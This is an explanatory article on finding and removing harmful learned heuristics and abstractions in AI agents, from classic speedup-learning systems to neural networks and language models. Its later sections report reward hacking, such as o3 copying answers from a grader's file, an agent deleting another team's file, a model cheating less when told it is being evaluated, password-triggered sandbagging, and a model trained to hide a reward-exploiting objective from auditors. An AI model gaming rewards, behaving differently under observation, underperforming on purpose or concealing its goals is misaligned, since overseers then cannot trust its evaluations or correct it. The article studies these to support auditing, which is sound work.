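# Removing harmful heuristics and abstractions from trained AI agents

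## Why do trained agents learn heuristics and abstractions, and when are these harmful?

An AI agent is a computer program that observes a situation and chooses an action, usually many times in a row. Examples include a chess program and a language model (a program that produces text) that runs commands on a computer to finish a programming task. The agent's policy is the rule that links situations to actions. In most modern agents, this rule is determined by the weights of a neural network, not written by a programmer. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that control how the network turns an input into an output.

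Engineers set a network's weights by gradient training. A training program measures the error of the network's output on a batch of examples, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the error, makes all those changes at once and moves on to the next batch. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the agent's own attempts at a task, and the program adjusts the weights to make actions with a high numerical reward more likely. Fine-tuning trains a working network further, usually for a shorter time.

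Trained agents usually learn shortcuts rather than a separate answer for every situation they might meet. A heuristic is a learned rule that takes little computation and usually gives a good enough answer. An abstraction is a learned grouping that treats different situations, or different sequences of actions, as one. Many of these shortcuts are useful. According to *The Value of Abstraction*, a review of reinforcement learning research, abstraction can guide exploration, help an agent generalise and let it trade solution quality against learning time. A heuristic or abstraction is harmful when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, when it fails in new conditions, or when it serves a goal that the designers did not intend.

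Early symbolic learners stored their rules as separate items and could discard the ones that did not help. A neural network doesn't store what it learns as separate rules, so anyone who wants to remove a harmful pattern must first work out what the pattern is and where in the network it is stored.

### How limited capacity produces abstraction

A resource-limited agent has too little memory, computation, data or time to treat every situation separately. Researchers have often regarded abstraction as extra work, since something has to sort the situations into groups. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, argue the reverse. Telling situations apart is the expensive part, and an agent that cannot afford it will treat them alike. In their model the agent adopts the policy that maximises

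expected utility − (1/β) × I(action; situation).

Expected utility is the average reward. The term I is the mutual information between action and situation, which is how much an onlooker learns about the situation by seeing only the action. It is zero when the agent does the same thing everywhere and large when each situation has its own response. The number β sets the penalty on this information. As β grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and the best policy approaches that of an agent without limits. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy becomes the single response that does best on average across all situations. A low β can represent weak hardware, but Genewein and Braun also trace such limits to short deadlines, scarce memory, small samples and noisy signals.

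Suppose an agent meets a common situation 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. Action A is right in the common situation and action B in the rare one. A right action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. An agent without limits would earn 1 every time, but its actions would have to carry 0.325 nats of information about the situation per decision (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At β = 2, the penalty for this information is 0.325/2, or about 0.16, while the gain over always choosing A is only 0.10. A limited agent therefore does better by always choosing A than by distinguishing the two situations perfectly.

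Partial discrimination might still be. To check, start from an agent that always chooses A and let it choose B a tiny share of the time, mostly where B is right. In Genewein and Braun's solution, the probability of an action in a given situation is its overall frequency multiplied by e^(β × utility) and then rescaled. It follows that the change pays only if

0.9 e^(−β) + 0.1 e^β > 1.

The first term covers the common situation, where B earns 1 less than A, and the second covers the rare one, where B earns 1 more. Multiplying by 10 e^β and rearranging gives (e^β − 1)(e^β − 9) > 0, so β must exceed ln 9 (about 2.2). For any β up to that value, the best policy chooses A in both situations and earns 0.9.

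If the frequencies then reverse, so that the formerly rare situation occurs 90% of the time, the same policy earns 0.1. An equally limited agent that learned after the reversal would always choose B and earn 0.9, so the loss comes from the stale policy and could be fixed without extra capacity. Solving the equations for larger values of β gives the following.

| β | Right in the common situation | Right in the rare situation | Average reward | Average reward after the reversal, same policy |
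|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 55% | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Between β = 2 and β = 3, the ordinary reward rises by 0.05, while the reward after the reversal rises by 0.50. These two agents would therefore score almost the same on a test with the usual mix of situations. The threshold rises as the rare situation becomes less frequent. If it occurs 1% of the time, the best policy responds to it only when β exceeds ln 99, about 4.6.

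Genewein and Braun's example has two tasks and four actions. Each task has a specialised action that earns 1 in that task and nothing in the other, and a compromise action earns 0.7 in both. At β = 100 the agent uses the specialised actions, and at β = 1 it always uses the compromise. *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) ext​ends the model to a shop's recommender system, which earns 3 for suggesting the ideal companion to a purchase, 2.2 for the best-seller in its category and 1.6 for the best-seller in a broader category. At β = 1.3 the system mostly suggested category best-sellers. As β changed, it switched abruptly between levels of grouping.

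The groups in these simulations depend on the reward, and their members need not resemble each other. In another simulation, an animal with ample resources distinguished medium-sized animals from large ones and told the small ones apart individually. With fewer resources for choosing actions, it distinguished only prey from predators. This makes harmful abstractions harder to find in a trained agent, because the groups may not match any category a person would think to look for.

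The model describes the best policy for a given capacity but doesn't account for how hard that policy is to find. A network that learns by small gradient steps may end up with a cruder policy than its size would allow.

### Heuristics inside a language model

Learned heuristics can be studied unusually closely in arithmetic, because the right answer is always known and researchers can generate as many test cases as they like. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. They gave it short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the neurons that produce the answer. Each neuron computes one number from its input, and the higher that number, the more strongly the neuron adds its own fixed contribution to the network's running result. They replaced one neuron's activity at a time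 with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

Most of these neurons are simple detectors. One responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, when one of the numbers is in a certain interval, or when the result leaves a certain remainder. For 226 − 68, several detectors each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer without any single neuron computing the result. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such heuristic.

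A neuron's activity can match a rule even if the neuron does not help produce the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues used ablation, which means switching off or deleting part of a network. They switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type and compared sums to which the heuristic applied with sums to which it did not. Accuracy on the relevant sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on the others fell less. Then, for each sum, they switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. Because several heuristics support the same answer, an engineer who removes only one may find the behaviour weaker but still there.

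The heuristics also explain some of the errors. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, Nikankin and colleagues found that more neurons applied, on average, to the sums the model got wrong. They had suspected that the model fails on sums that too few heuristics cover. The neurons' combined push towards the correct number was slightly weaker on the sums it got wrong.

To see how the heuristics arise, Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training, from step 23,000, the earliest at which the model did arithmetic well, to the last at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each stage, neurons that would keep their role to the end supplied on average 79% of what all the heuristics contributed to accuracy. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, which is evidence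 against the model having first used some other method and later replaced it. The researchers suggest that networks may learn simple strategies early and keep reinforcing them, but they did not test whether different training would prevent this.

A model can use the same heuristic for several kinds of input. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared written equations, word problems and Python code in three Llama models and found a small group of neurons used in all three formats. Ablating these neurons impaired arithmetic in each format. When the larger model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. An engineer who found a harmful heuristic in equations would therefore have reason to expect it in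 code too, and carelessly removing the shared neurons would damage arithmetic in both.

These neurons may not be independent rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) found signs that they belong to larger circuits that each handle one digit of the answer. A detector for even results was part of the circuit for the units digit, and a detector for results from 900 to 999 was part of the circuit for the hundreds digit. The study was small and its findings are preliminary. If they hold up, deleting a "heuristic" would break one step of an orderly procedure, which could cause wider damage than deleting an independent rule.

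### Unlearning, suppression and removal

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) links the term to the influence of specific training examples. This definition suits cases where a person asks a company to delete their records, but it suits heuristics less well, because a detector for results between 150 and 180 was presumably learned from a great many sums, nearly all of them harmless.

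Engineers usually describe the target with examples instead, using a forget set to show what the model should lose and a retain set to show what it should keep. For the agent that always chooses A, the forget set would hold rare situations where A is the wrong choice, and the retain set would hold common situations. A successful method changes behaviour on the forget set and preserves it on the retain set. Overwriting also trains a new response, here action B, for the situations that used to trigger the harmful pattern.

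Good results on both sets do not show whether the pattern was removed or only suppressed. A suppressed behaviour no longer appears, but the machinery that produces it is still in the model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 was given a honeypot, a task with a deliberately tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The weights of Fable 5.2 were identical in both conditions, so an examiner who saw only the 7% would have badly misjudged what the model does elsewhere. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison rests on one added sentence.

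A relearning test is a more direct way to check whether the mechanism behind an old pattern remains hidden in the altered model. Researchers briefly train the model again and measure how quickly the pattern returns. If it returns much faster than it was first learned, that suggests much of the mechanism was still in place.

### Three kinds of harm

A pattern can leave an agent worse off even when its response is always correct. In the worked example at β = 2, a separate response for the rare situation raises reward by 0.10, but telling the situations apart carries a penalty of about 0.16. Deleting the response is the natural remedy, because the agent can fall back on what it does everywhere else. Any evaluation of the result has to count the penalty as well as the reward.

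An abstraction can also start out cheap and become expensive. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, proves that when an agent works with a simplified version of its task, the error in its estimates of future reward is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. Learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving the simplified task. Abstraction error measures what the simplification throws away. Early in training the learning error dominates, and a coarse grouping helps. Once it has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, further practice within the same grouping brings little, and Rosas's rule is to refine the grouping at that point. He tested the rule only on small problems in which a program can list every state. Still, the analysis suggests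 that the cure for an outgrown abstraction is often to split it, since deleting it outright would throw away what the agent learned with its help.

Other patterns work well until conditions change, as the always-A policy did. Language models have heuristics with the same weakness. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models behaved more as if they weighed two separate cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, than as if they converted both lengths to a common unit. Their answers were reliable when the cues agreed or one clearly outweighed the other, but became unreliable when the cues conflicted and nearly cancelled out. In one model's close comparisons of metric lengths, the directions of the two cues explained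 76% of the variation in its preferences, while the true difference in length explained 2%.

Deleting such a heuristic would also remove the many right answers it gives. A better remedy for this harm is to overwrite the heuristic by training the agent on examples from the conditions in which it fails. In the worked example, overwriting would raise the agent from 0.1 to 0.9 after the reversal. But the agent would do just as badly if the old frequencies returned, unless it had the capacity to keep both responses.

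The remaining harm comes from a faulty reward. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the scoring program in the worked example mistakenly rewards action A in both situations, always choosing A earns 1 at every value of β. With the original frequencies, that choice is right by the designers' standard only 90% of the time. Neither extra capacity nor further training on the same score helps.

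Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on small grid games. The agent saw one score, while a hidden score measured what the researchers wanted. In a game called Boat Race, the agent collects points for crossing arrow tiles, and the designers want it to complete laps. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights reached a visible score of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, where full laps would have brought about 50. The same models had shown no such gap before this training. Full laps would have earned more on the visible score too, so the reward alone does not explain the behavior. The models found this shortcut at once, and training reinforced it before they ever tried a lap. In another game, prompts that urged the agent to explore delayed a similar shortcut but did not prevent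 it.

Commercial agents game their tasks at very different rates. In tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one test, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

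If the reward is faulty, the scoring has to be repaired before anyone works on the agent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured the effect of such repairs. One task asked agents to search a 50-megabyte log for matching records, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file that contained the answers and was meant for the grading program, and copied them in two steps. Once the file was out of reach, o3 solved the task without cheating. Across the benchmark, closing such loopholes cut the rate of cheating by 87.7% without lowering the success rate.

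Such repairs don't change the agent's weights, however, so it may carry the habit into the next environment that has a loophole. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share a design and an initial round of training. On the same tasks, DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, cheated 13.9% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. But it indicates that the tendency lies partly in the trained model, so overwriting or unlearning would have to change the model itself. The score needs to be fixed before any further training, because an agent retrained on the old score can learn the shortcut again.

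## When does a limited agent do better by discarding what it has learned?

In the 1980s, researchers who built problem-solving programs found that learning could slow a program down even when everything it learned was correct. These programs searched for a solution by trying one action after another and backing up when they reached a dead end. To shorten later searches, some stored macros from the problems they solved, which are sequences of actions saved as a single step. Others stored control rules about what to try first or skip. For example, a program that has to put toy block X on Y and Y on Z can learn to put Y on Z first, because otherwise it will have to take X off again to move Y.

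A program has to check a control rule's conditions at every decision where the rule might apply, including the many where it doesn't. In *An Empirical Approach to Solving the General Utility Problem in Speedup Learning*, Chaudhry and Holder define the "utility problem" as the eventual decline in performance as learned knowledge accumulates. In their account, the work needed to solve a problem falls at first and then rises. Macros also add work when they fail to reach the goal, because the program then goes back to single actions and repeats some of the search it has just done.

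### Minton's measure

Steven Minton gave the trade-off a formula for PRODIGY, a planning program that learned control rules:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of testing.

The saving is the search time that the rule eliminates when it applies, and the frequency is the share of tests in which it applies. Testing the rule takes time whether or not it applies. A rule that saves 50 milliseconds, applies once in 20 decisions and takes 4 milliseconds to test therefore has a utility of 50/20 − 4, a loss of 1.5 milliseconds per decision. It would break even if it applied in 8% of decisions, or if the test took 2.5 milliseconds.

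PRODIGY estimated the time a rule saved from a single problem and credited the rule with that amount each time it applied. It measured the time spent testing the rule directly, and dropped the rule once the total testing time exceeded the total estimated saving. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, objected that one problem may be unrepresentative and that the method ignores interactions between rules. They noted that the rules PRODIGY kept could make it up to ten times slower than it was before learning.

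Rules that each save time alone can slow an agent down when they interact. Suppose two rules each take 3 milliseconds to test, and both eliminate the same 50 milliseconds of search in the same 10% of decisions. Either rule alone saves an average of 5 − 3 = 2 milliseconds per decision. Together they still eliminate only 5 milliseconds of search but take 6 to test, so the pair adds 1 millisecond per decision, whereas PRODIGY's method would calculate a saving of 4. The value of a rule therefore depends on which others are present. Scott and Markovitch (1990), in *Knowledge Considered Harmful*, concluded that any procedure for minimising the harm has to consider every possible subset of the stored knowledge, and even 20 rules have more than a million subsets.

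### Forgetting at random

Markovitch and Scott (1988), in *The Role of Forgetting in Learning*, experimented with FUNES, a program that learned macros for finding its way through a network of states. Most of the macros had negative value, although all of them were correct and came from solving similar problems. FUNES became much more efficient when the researchers deleted macros according to how much search each one saved and how often the program used it. Deleting macros at random worked just as well.

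Their explanation is that FUNES had learned many alternative routes between the same states. Every macro gave the search another branch to consider, but losing one rarely mattered because another route remained. Chaudhry and Holder also treat the amount of knowledge as more important than the choice of rules. In the domains they studied, a program reached the minimum of the cost curve by keeping every rule from its first few training problems (fewer than five). Random deletion is safe only where there is this much duplication, because deleting a macro that is the only route to some state would hurt the program.

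### Filters and the Lassy experiments

In a later paper, *Information Filtering*, Markovitch and Scott (1993) called knowledge harmful if removing it would improve the system's performance. By this definition, even a rule that is sometimes wrong can be worth keeping. Whether knowledge is harmful depends on the problems the system faces, how it solves them and what else it knows. Markovitch and Scott distinguished five places where a system can filter what it learns.

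| Filter | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Chooses the examples to learn from | Training next on examples the program got wrong |
| Attention | Chooses which parts of an example to learn from | Ignoring features that carry little information |
| Acquisition | Rejects new knowledge before storing it | Rejecting long macros, which seldom apply |
| Retention | Deletes stored knowledge | A checkers program dropping the board positions it used least |
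| Utilisation | Keeps knowledge but blocks its use on some problems | Using a learned rule only if it solves the whole problem |

In this scheme, forgetting is the retention filter. Unlike an acquisition filter, it can draw on evidence of how a rule performed in use, but the system has to keep using a bad rule while that evidence comes in.

Markovitch and Scott compared several of these filters in Lassy, a system meant to speed up programs written in Prolog. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and it answers a question by searching for a proof. Whenever Lassy proved an intermediate statement, it stored the statement as a lemma to avoid proving it again. The test database described a computer network and helped users find faults. After 25 training problems, Lassy had stored 117 lemmas, and solving a separate set of 20 problems took about twice as much work as it had before training.

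The researchers first tried an acquisition filter that accepted only lemmas that were hard to prove. Low thresholds helped a little. The highest threshold admitted only 19 lemmas and returned performance to roughly its level without any. They then tried a retention filter, which scored each lemma by how hard it was to prove and how recently and often Lassy had used it, and deleted the lowest-scoring 12 at a time. Lassy stayed slower than it had been without lemmas until almost all of them were gone. Deleting the second-last group produced the largest improvement, so some of the most harmful lemmas had among the highest scores.

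The score failed because the same lemma could help with one question and hurt with another. Suppose a program is looking for a route from A and has stored a lemma that lets it jump from B to C. The jump saves work if the destination lies beyond C. But if no route exists, the program jumps to C, searches everything beyond it, fails, backs up to B, reaches C again by ordinary steps and repeats the search. With many stored jumps, the repetitions multiply. In one of the paper's examples, the most distant machine is nine links away, and a full set of lemmas creates 512 (2⁹) ways to discover a single connection.

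Lassy therefore needed a utilisation filter. During training, it recorded how often each type of question succeeded. When the estimated chance of success was below 50%, it switched off all lemmas for that branch of the search. With the filter, Lassy was 2.5 times as efficient on the test problems as it was with no lemmas. Suppressing the lemmas in the right places worked far better than deleting them, because deletion also lost their benefits. The evidence comes from a single database, with training and test questions of the same kind. If users began to ask different questions, the recorded success rates could lead to lemmas being switched off in the wrong places.

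### COMPOSER's test for each rule

Gratch and DeJong kept PRODIGY's method of proposing rules but changed how the program selected them. Their system, COMPOSER, goes through its training problems once.

1. It solves the next problem using only the rules it has already adopted, and adds any newly proposed rules to a list of candidates.
2. During the search it checks the conditions of every candidate but does not act on them. Afterwards it works out which parts of the search each candidate would have avoided, and subtracts the time spent on testing. The result is the candidate's utility on that problem.
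3. It discards candidates whose average utility is significantly negative. If any are significantly positive, it adopts the one with the highest average.
4. After adopting a rule, it erases the statistics for the remaining candidates, because they describe a planner that did not yet have the new rule.

Once COMPOSER has adopted one of the two overlapping rules above, the other saves no more time and would slow each decision by 3 milliseconds, so COMPOSER discards it.

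The statistical test determines how many problems are enough. If a candidate's average utility over n problems is m and its standard deviation is s, COMPOSER decides once

n > a² × s² / m²,

apart from a small correction to s and a minimum number of problems. The constant a depends on the required confidence, and is about 1.64 for the 90% that Gratch and DeJong used. To get a sense of the numbers, treat each decision in the earlier example as one observation. The rule that loses 1.5 milliseconds on average has a standard deviation of about 10.9, so the test would need around 140 observations to reject it. If the rule applied in one decision out of 10, it would gain 1 millisecond on average with a standard deviation of 15, and the test would need around 610 to accept it. Rules close to break-even take longest to judge, though a mistake about them also costs least.

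The 90% applies to each rule separately, so testing many candidates raises the chance that at least one bad rule gets through. Gratch and DeJong acknowledge this but did not find it to be a significant problem in practice.

They compared COMPOSER with other selection methods in three planning domains, using 100 training problems, 100 test problems and eight repetitions. All the methods chose from rules produced by the same learning module. COMPOSER did best in every domain. In one domain it adopted no rules, and apparently none would have helped. A method that judged rules by their logical form, without measuring their utility, did worst in all three. A stricter statistical method, PALO, adopted nothing within 100 problems. In one domain, given many more problems, it produced a faster planner than COMPOSER did, but the training took a great deal of computation.

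COMPOSER can't always evaluate rules that only change the order in which the planner tries things. Such a rule may send the planner down a path it never explored, and the search record doesn't show how long that path would have taken. COMPOSER also has no step for removing a rule once adopted, so a rule that passed the test stays even if the problems later change and make it harmful.

### Ill-suited skills in reinforcement learning

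Reinforcement learning has its own version of the macro, called an option. An option, such as "walk to the north door", consists of a set of situations in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) developed the framework without taking a position on the utility problem for macros. In *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997) found that macros could speed learning up or slow it down, depending on how well they suited the task. Macros changed both where the agent explored and how it learned from what it found, and in the paper's simple example the effect on learning appeared to be larger.

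Botvinick, Niv and Barto (2009), in *Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations*, showed that options can help or hinder learning. Their simulated agent moved through a building with four rooms, either one square at a time or by using options. Options that led to the doorways helped it learn the way to a goal in another room. Options that led to windows, which didn't help it reach the goal, made it spend time on poor routes and learn more slowly.

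The researchers then opened a shortcut between two of the rooms and trained agents with and without the same doorway options that had helped before the shortcut opened. Late in training, agents that could only take single steps used the shortcut in 79% of episodes and needed 9.73 steps on average. Agents that also had the doorway options never used it and needed 11.79. They could have taken the same single steps, but the options had drawn their exploration towards the doors. In theory, such an agent can still find the shortest path, but this is guaranteed only if it learns extremely slowly.

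Forgetting can weaken this kind of habit. In *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, Barrett and Zollman (2008) studied games in which simulated agents develop a shared set of signals by trial and error. The agents were more likely to reach an optimal language with each of three learning rules that discarded old experience, because past partial success did less to reinforce a mediocre language.

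Whether an agent should lose a skill also depends on whether it can manage without it. In *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Matthews, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) trained agents on tasks from the dungeon game NetHack, using separate networks that had each mastered one skill, such as picking up an object. In one method, based on options, the agent could act only by handing control to one of these skill networks. In two others, called kickstarting and hierarchical kickstarting, the agent had its own network and learned partly by imitating the skill networks. The hierarchical version also learned which skill network to imitate at each moment.

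On six of the tasks, Matthews and colleagues added a useless skill or removed a useful one. The options agent did only slightly worse with the useless skill, but much worse without the useful one, because it couldn't learn a replacement. But for both kickstarting methods, adding a useless skill did more damage than removing a useful one. The researchers suggest that the remaining skills guided exploration well enough, while an irrelevant one diluted that guidance. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, an agent that can still learn gains more from a small set of relevant skills than from a complete set.

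### Why deletion is exact only for separate rules

An unhelpful skill network is easy to remove before training because it is a separate object. A lemma in Lassy is also a separate object, so deleting one leaves the other 116 unchanged, and the program then behaves as if it had never stored the deleted lemma. *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) used this property in a system that builds new programs from ones it learned earlier. Removing some of the stored programs greatly reduced the number of possibilities the system had to search and the number of examples it needed. Even exact deletion may not last, though. If Lassy keeps learning without a filter, it will store the deleted lemma again the next time it proves the same statement.

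After kickstarting, the agent's own network has imitated the skill networks, so deleting one of them no longer removes what the agent learned from it. That knowledge is now in weights that also produce the rest of the agent's behaviour. Minton's formula is also harder to apply here. A standard neural network does the same calculations for every input, so a useless pattern adds no testing time. It does harm by causing bad actions or by taking up capacity that other patterns could have used.

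The difficulty arises even in a network with only two weights. The network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results to score an action. The action is harmful in situation P but useful in Q and R, so an engineer wants to lower its score in P to 0 without changing its scores in Q and R.

| Situation | Inputs | Score with weights 3 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
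| P | 1 and 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 1 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| R | 1 and 0 | 3 | 1 |

Setting either weight to zero changes the scores for both P and Q and still leaves P above 0, so neither weight is "the rule for P". Changing both weights, to 1 and −1, gives the right result for P and Q but lowers the score for R from 3 to 1. No other choice of weights would avoid this, because the score for R is always halfway between the other two.

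Large networks have far more weights, so there is more room to change one response without disturbing another, but they also have far more situations to get right. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* describes how resetting part of a network and retraining it can help it generalise. However, a reset erases everything that part contained, useful or not. A more selective change depends on a well-chosen retain set. In the two-weight network, an engineer whose retain set contained only Q would see a perfect result and miss the damage to R.

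## How can tests and training records reveal a harmful pattern?

An engineer can't choose a forget set without knowing which situations trigger the harmful pattern. Before examining the network's internals, the engineer can investigate using tests and training records. Testing involves changing the agent's situation and measuring how its behaviour changes. With training records, the engineer can start from a bad response and work back to the examples that encouraged it.

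### Changing one feature of the environment

In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is usually close to the ball's height. An agent can therefore play well by tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This heuristic works in the ordinary game, so a high score doesn't reveal it. Maps of the screen areas that influenced one agent's choices didn't reveal it either, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles.

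*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Pong that exposes agents' dependence on the opponent's movements. A small program edits the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder, but agents with that dependence play worse.

The researchers built more than 200 such variations of Atari games. Most make the game easier or change something that shouldn't matter, such as a colour. They then tested agents trained only on the original games, using 17 games with one to four variations each and 30 rounds per version. To compare games with different scoring, they calculated

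change = [(altered score − random score in altered game) − (original score − random score in original game)] / (original score − random score in original game),

where the random score is what an agent earns by pressing buttons at random. (The denominator is taken as a positive number.) If an agent's score falls from 100 to 30 and random play earns 20 in both versions, the change is (10 − 80)/80, or −87.5%. The agent has lost most of what it had learned, although its raw score fell by only 70%.

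The table gives some of the raw scores for agents trained with three common reinforcement learning methods, DQN, PPO and IMPALA. In Freeway, the agent has to get a chicken across a busy road.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All blocks coloured red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
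| Freeway | All cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |

Testing an agent on several altered versions of a game reveals more than testing it on one. The PPO agent in Breakout could cope with red blocks but not with a red paddle and ball, which narrows down what its policy depends on. In Freeway, PPO did badly when the cars were stopped and very well when they were stopped at the edge, while IMPALA showed the opposite pattern. Two agents that play a game equally well can have different weaknesses, so each trained agent needs its own tests.

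An agent's score could also fall because the altered game is harder. To check this, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one of 15 games, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. People's scores rose in 13 games. They fell slightly in a bank robbery game with extra police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other standard agents did even worse.

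The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between people and agents. The researchers chose these 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, and the people could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were fixed. The human scores are more useful as evidence that most of the altered games are no harder than the originals.

A drop in score also does not identify the rule behind it. An agent may fail with a red ball because it learned a shortcut based on colour, or because the picture is unlike anything in its training. Agents that received a list of objects and positions instead of a picture were barely affected by colour changes, yet most still did badly when the gameplay changed.

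### The same question in two contexts

When a language model answers a prompt incorrectly, it may lack the ability to answer correctly, or a learned habit may block that ability in this context. To tell these apart, the tester can ask the same question with and without the suspected trigger, keeping everything else the same. A model that lacks the ability will fail both times.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used this method to verify examples of sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on a test. They trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points on some task, and the password could not contain any help with the answer.

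The gain also had to be statistically significant over 100 questions under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two contexts gave different results. Suppose a model answers 62 questions correctly without the password and 73 with it. If it got 13 right only with the password and 2 only without it, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time. If the counts were 30 and 19, the gain would still be 11 points, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

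Paired contexts can reveal bad conduct as well as poor performance. In the honeypot experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, for example, the two prompts differed by one sentence. Such pairs can also serve later as training examples for overwriting the habit.

The method's weakness is that the tester has to guess the trigger. Someone who tries the wrong password sees equally poor results with and without it, and may conclude that the model lacks the ability. A trigger can also be a combination of features. If a prompt can have or lack each of 20 features, changing them one at a time takes 20 comparisons, but there are 190 pairs and more than a million combinations overall.

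### Searching for a pattern that nobody suspects

Confirming a suspected pattern is much easier than finding an unsuspected one. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents built for both jobs. One agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another agent had to discover a model's hidden goal without a description, and succeeded in 13% of runs. The gap is large, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the two jobs involved different models and behaviours.

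In a blind audit, researchers plant an objective in a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a planted objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's responses during training in place of a human judge, and it had learned to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

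In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to responses with unnecessary decimals or film recommendations. They then rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of these quirks. The finished model exploited all of them, for example by writing that July has 31.0 days. Because it exploited even the five it had not been rewarded for, it had apparently learned a general rule of doing whatever reward models score highly.

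Talking to the copy didn't reveal the objective. After the training in concealment, an automated interviewer obtained almost no admissions, even when the interviewer already knew the objective. The researchers also tried having the model write the user's next message, or complete a passage about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. These methods had drawn out relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts in the original audit, but they produced almost nothing with the copy.

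Anthropic's AI investigators did better when they could do more than talk to the model. The most important tools for winning the game were those for examining the network's internal activity and searching the training data. Single investigators often fixated on an early guess, and pooling the findings of many raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. But Anthropic had developed the investigators on this same game, so they may do worse on a new one.

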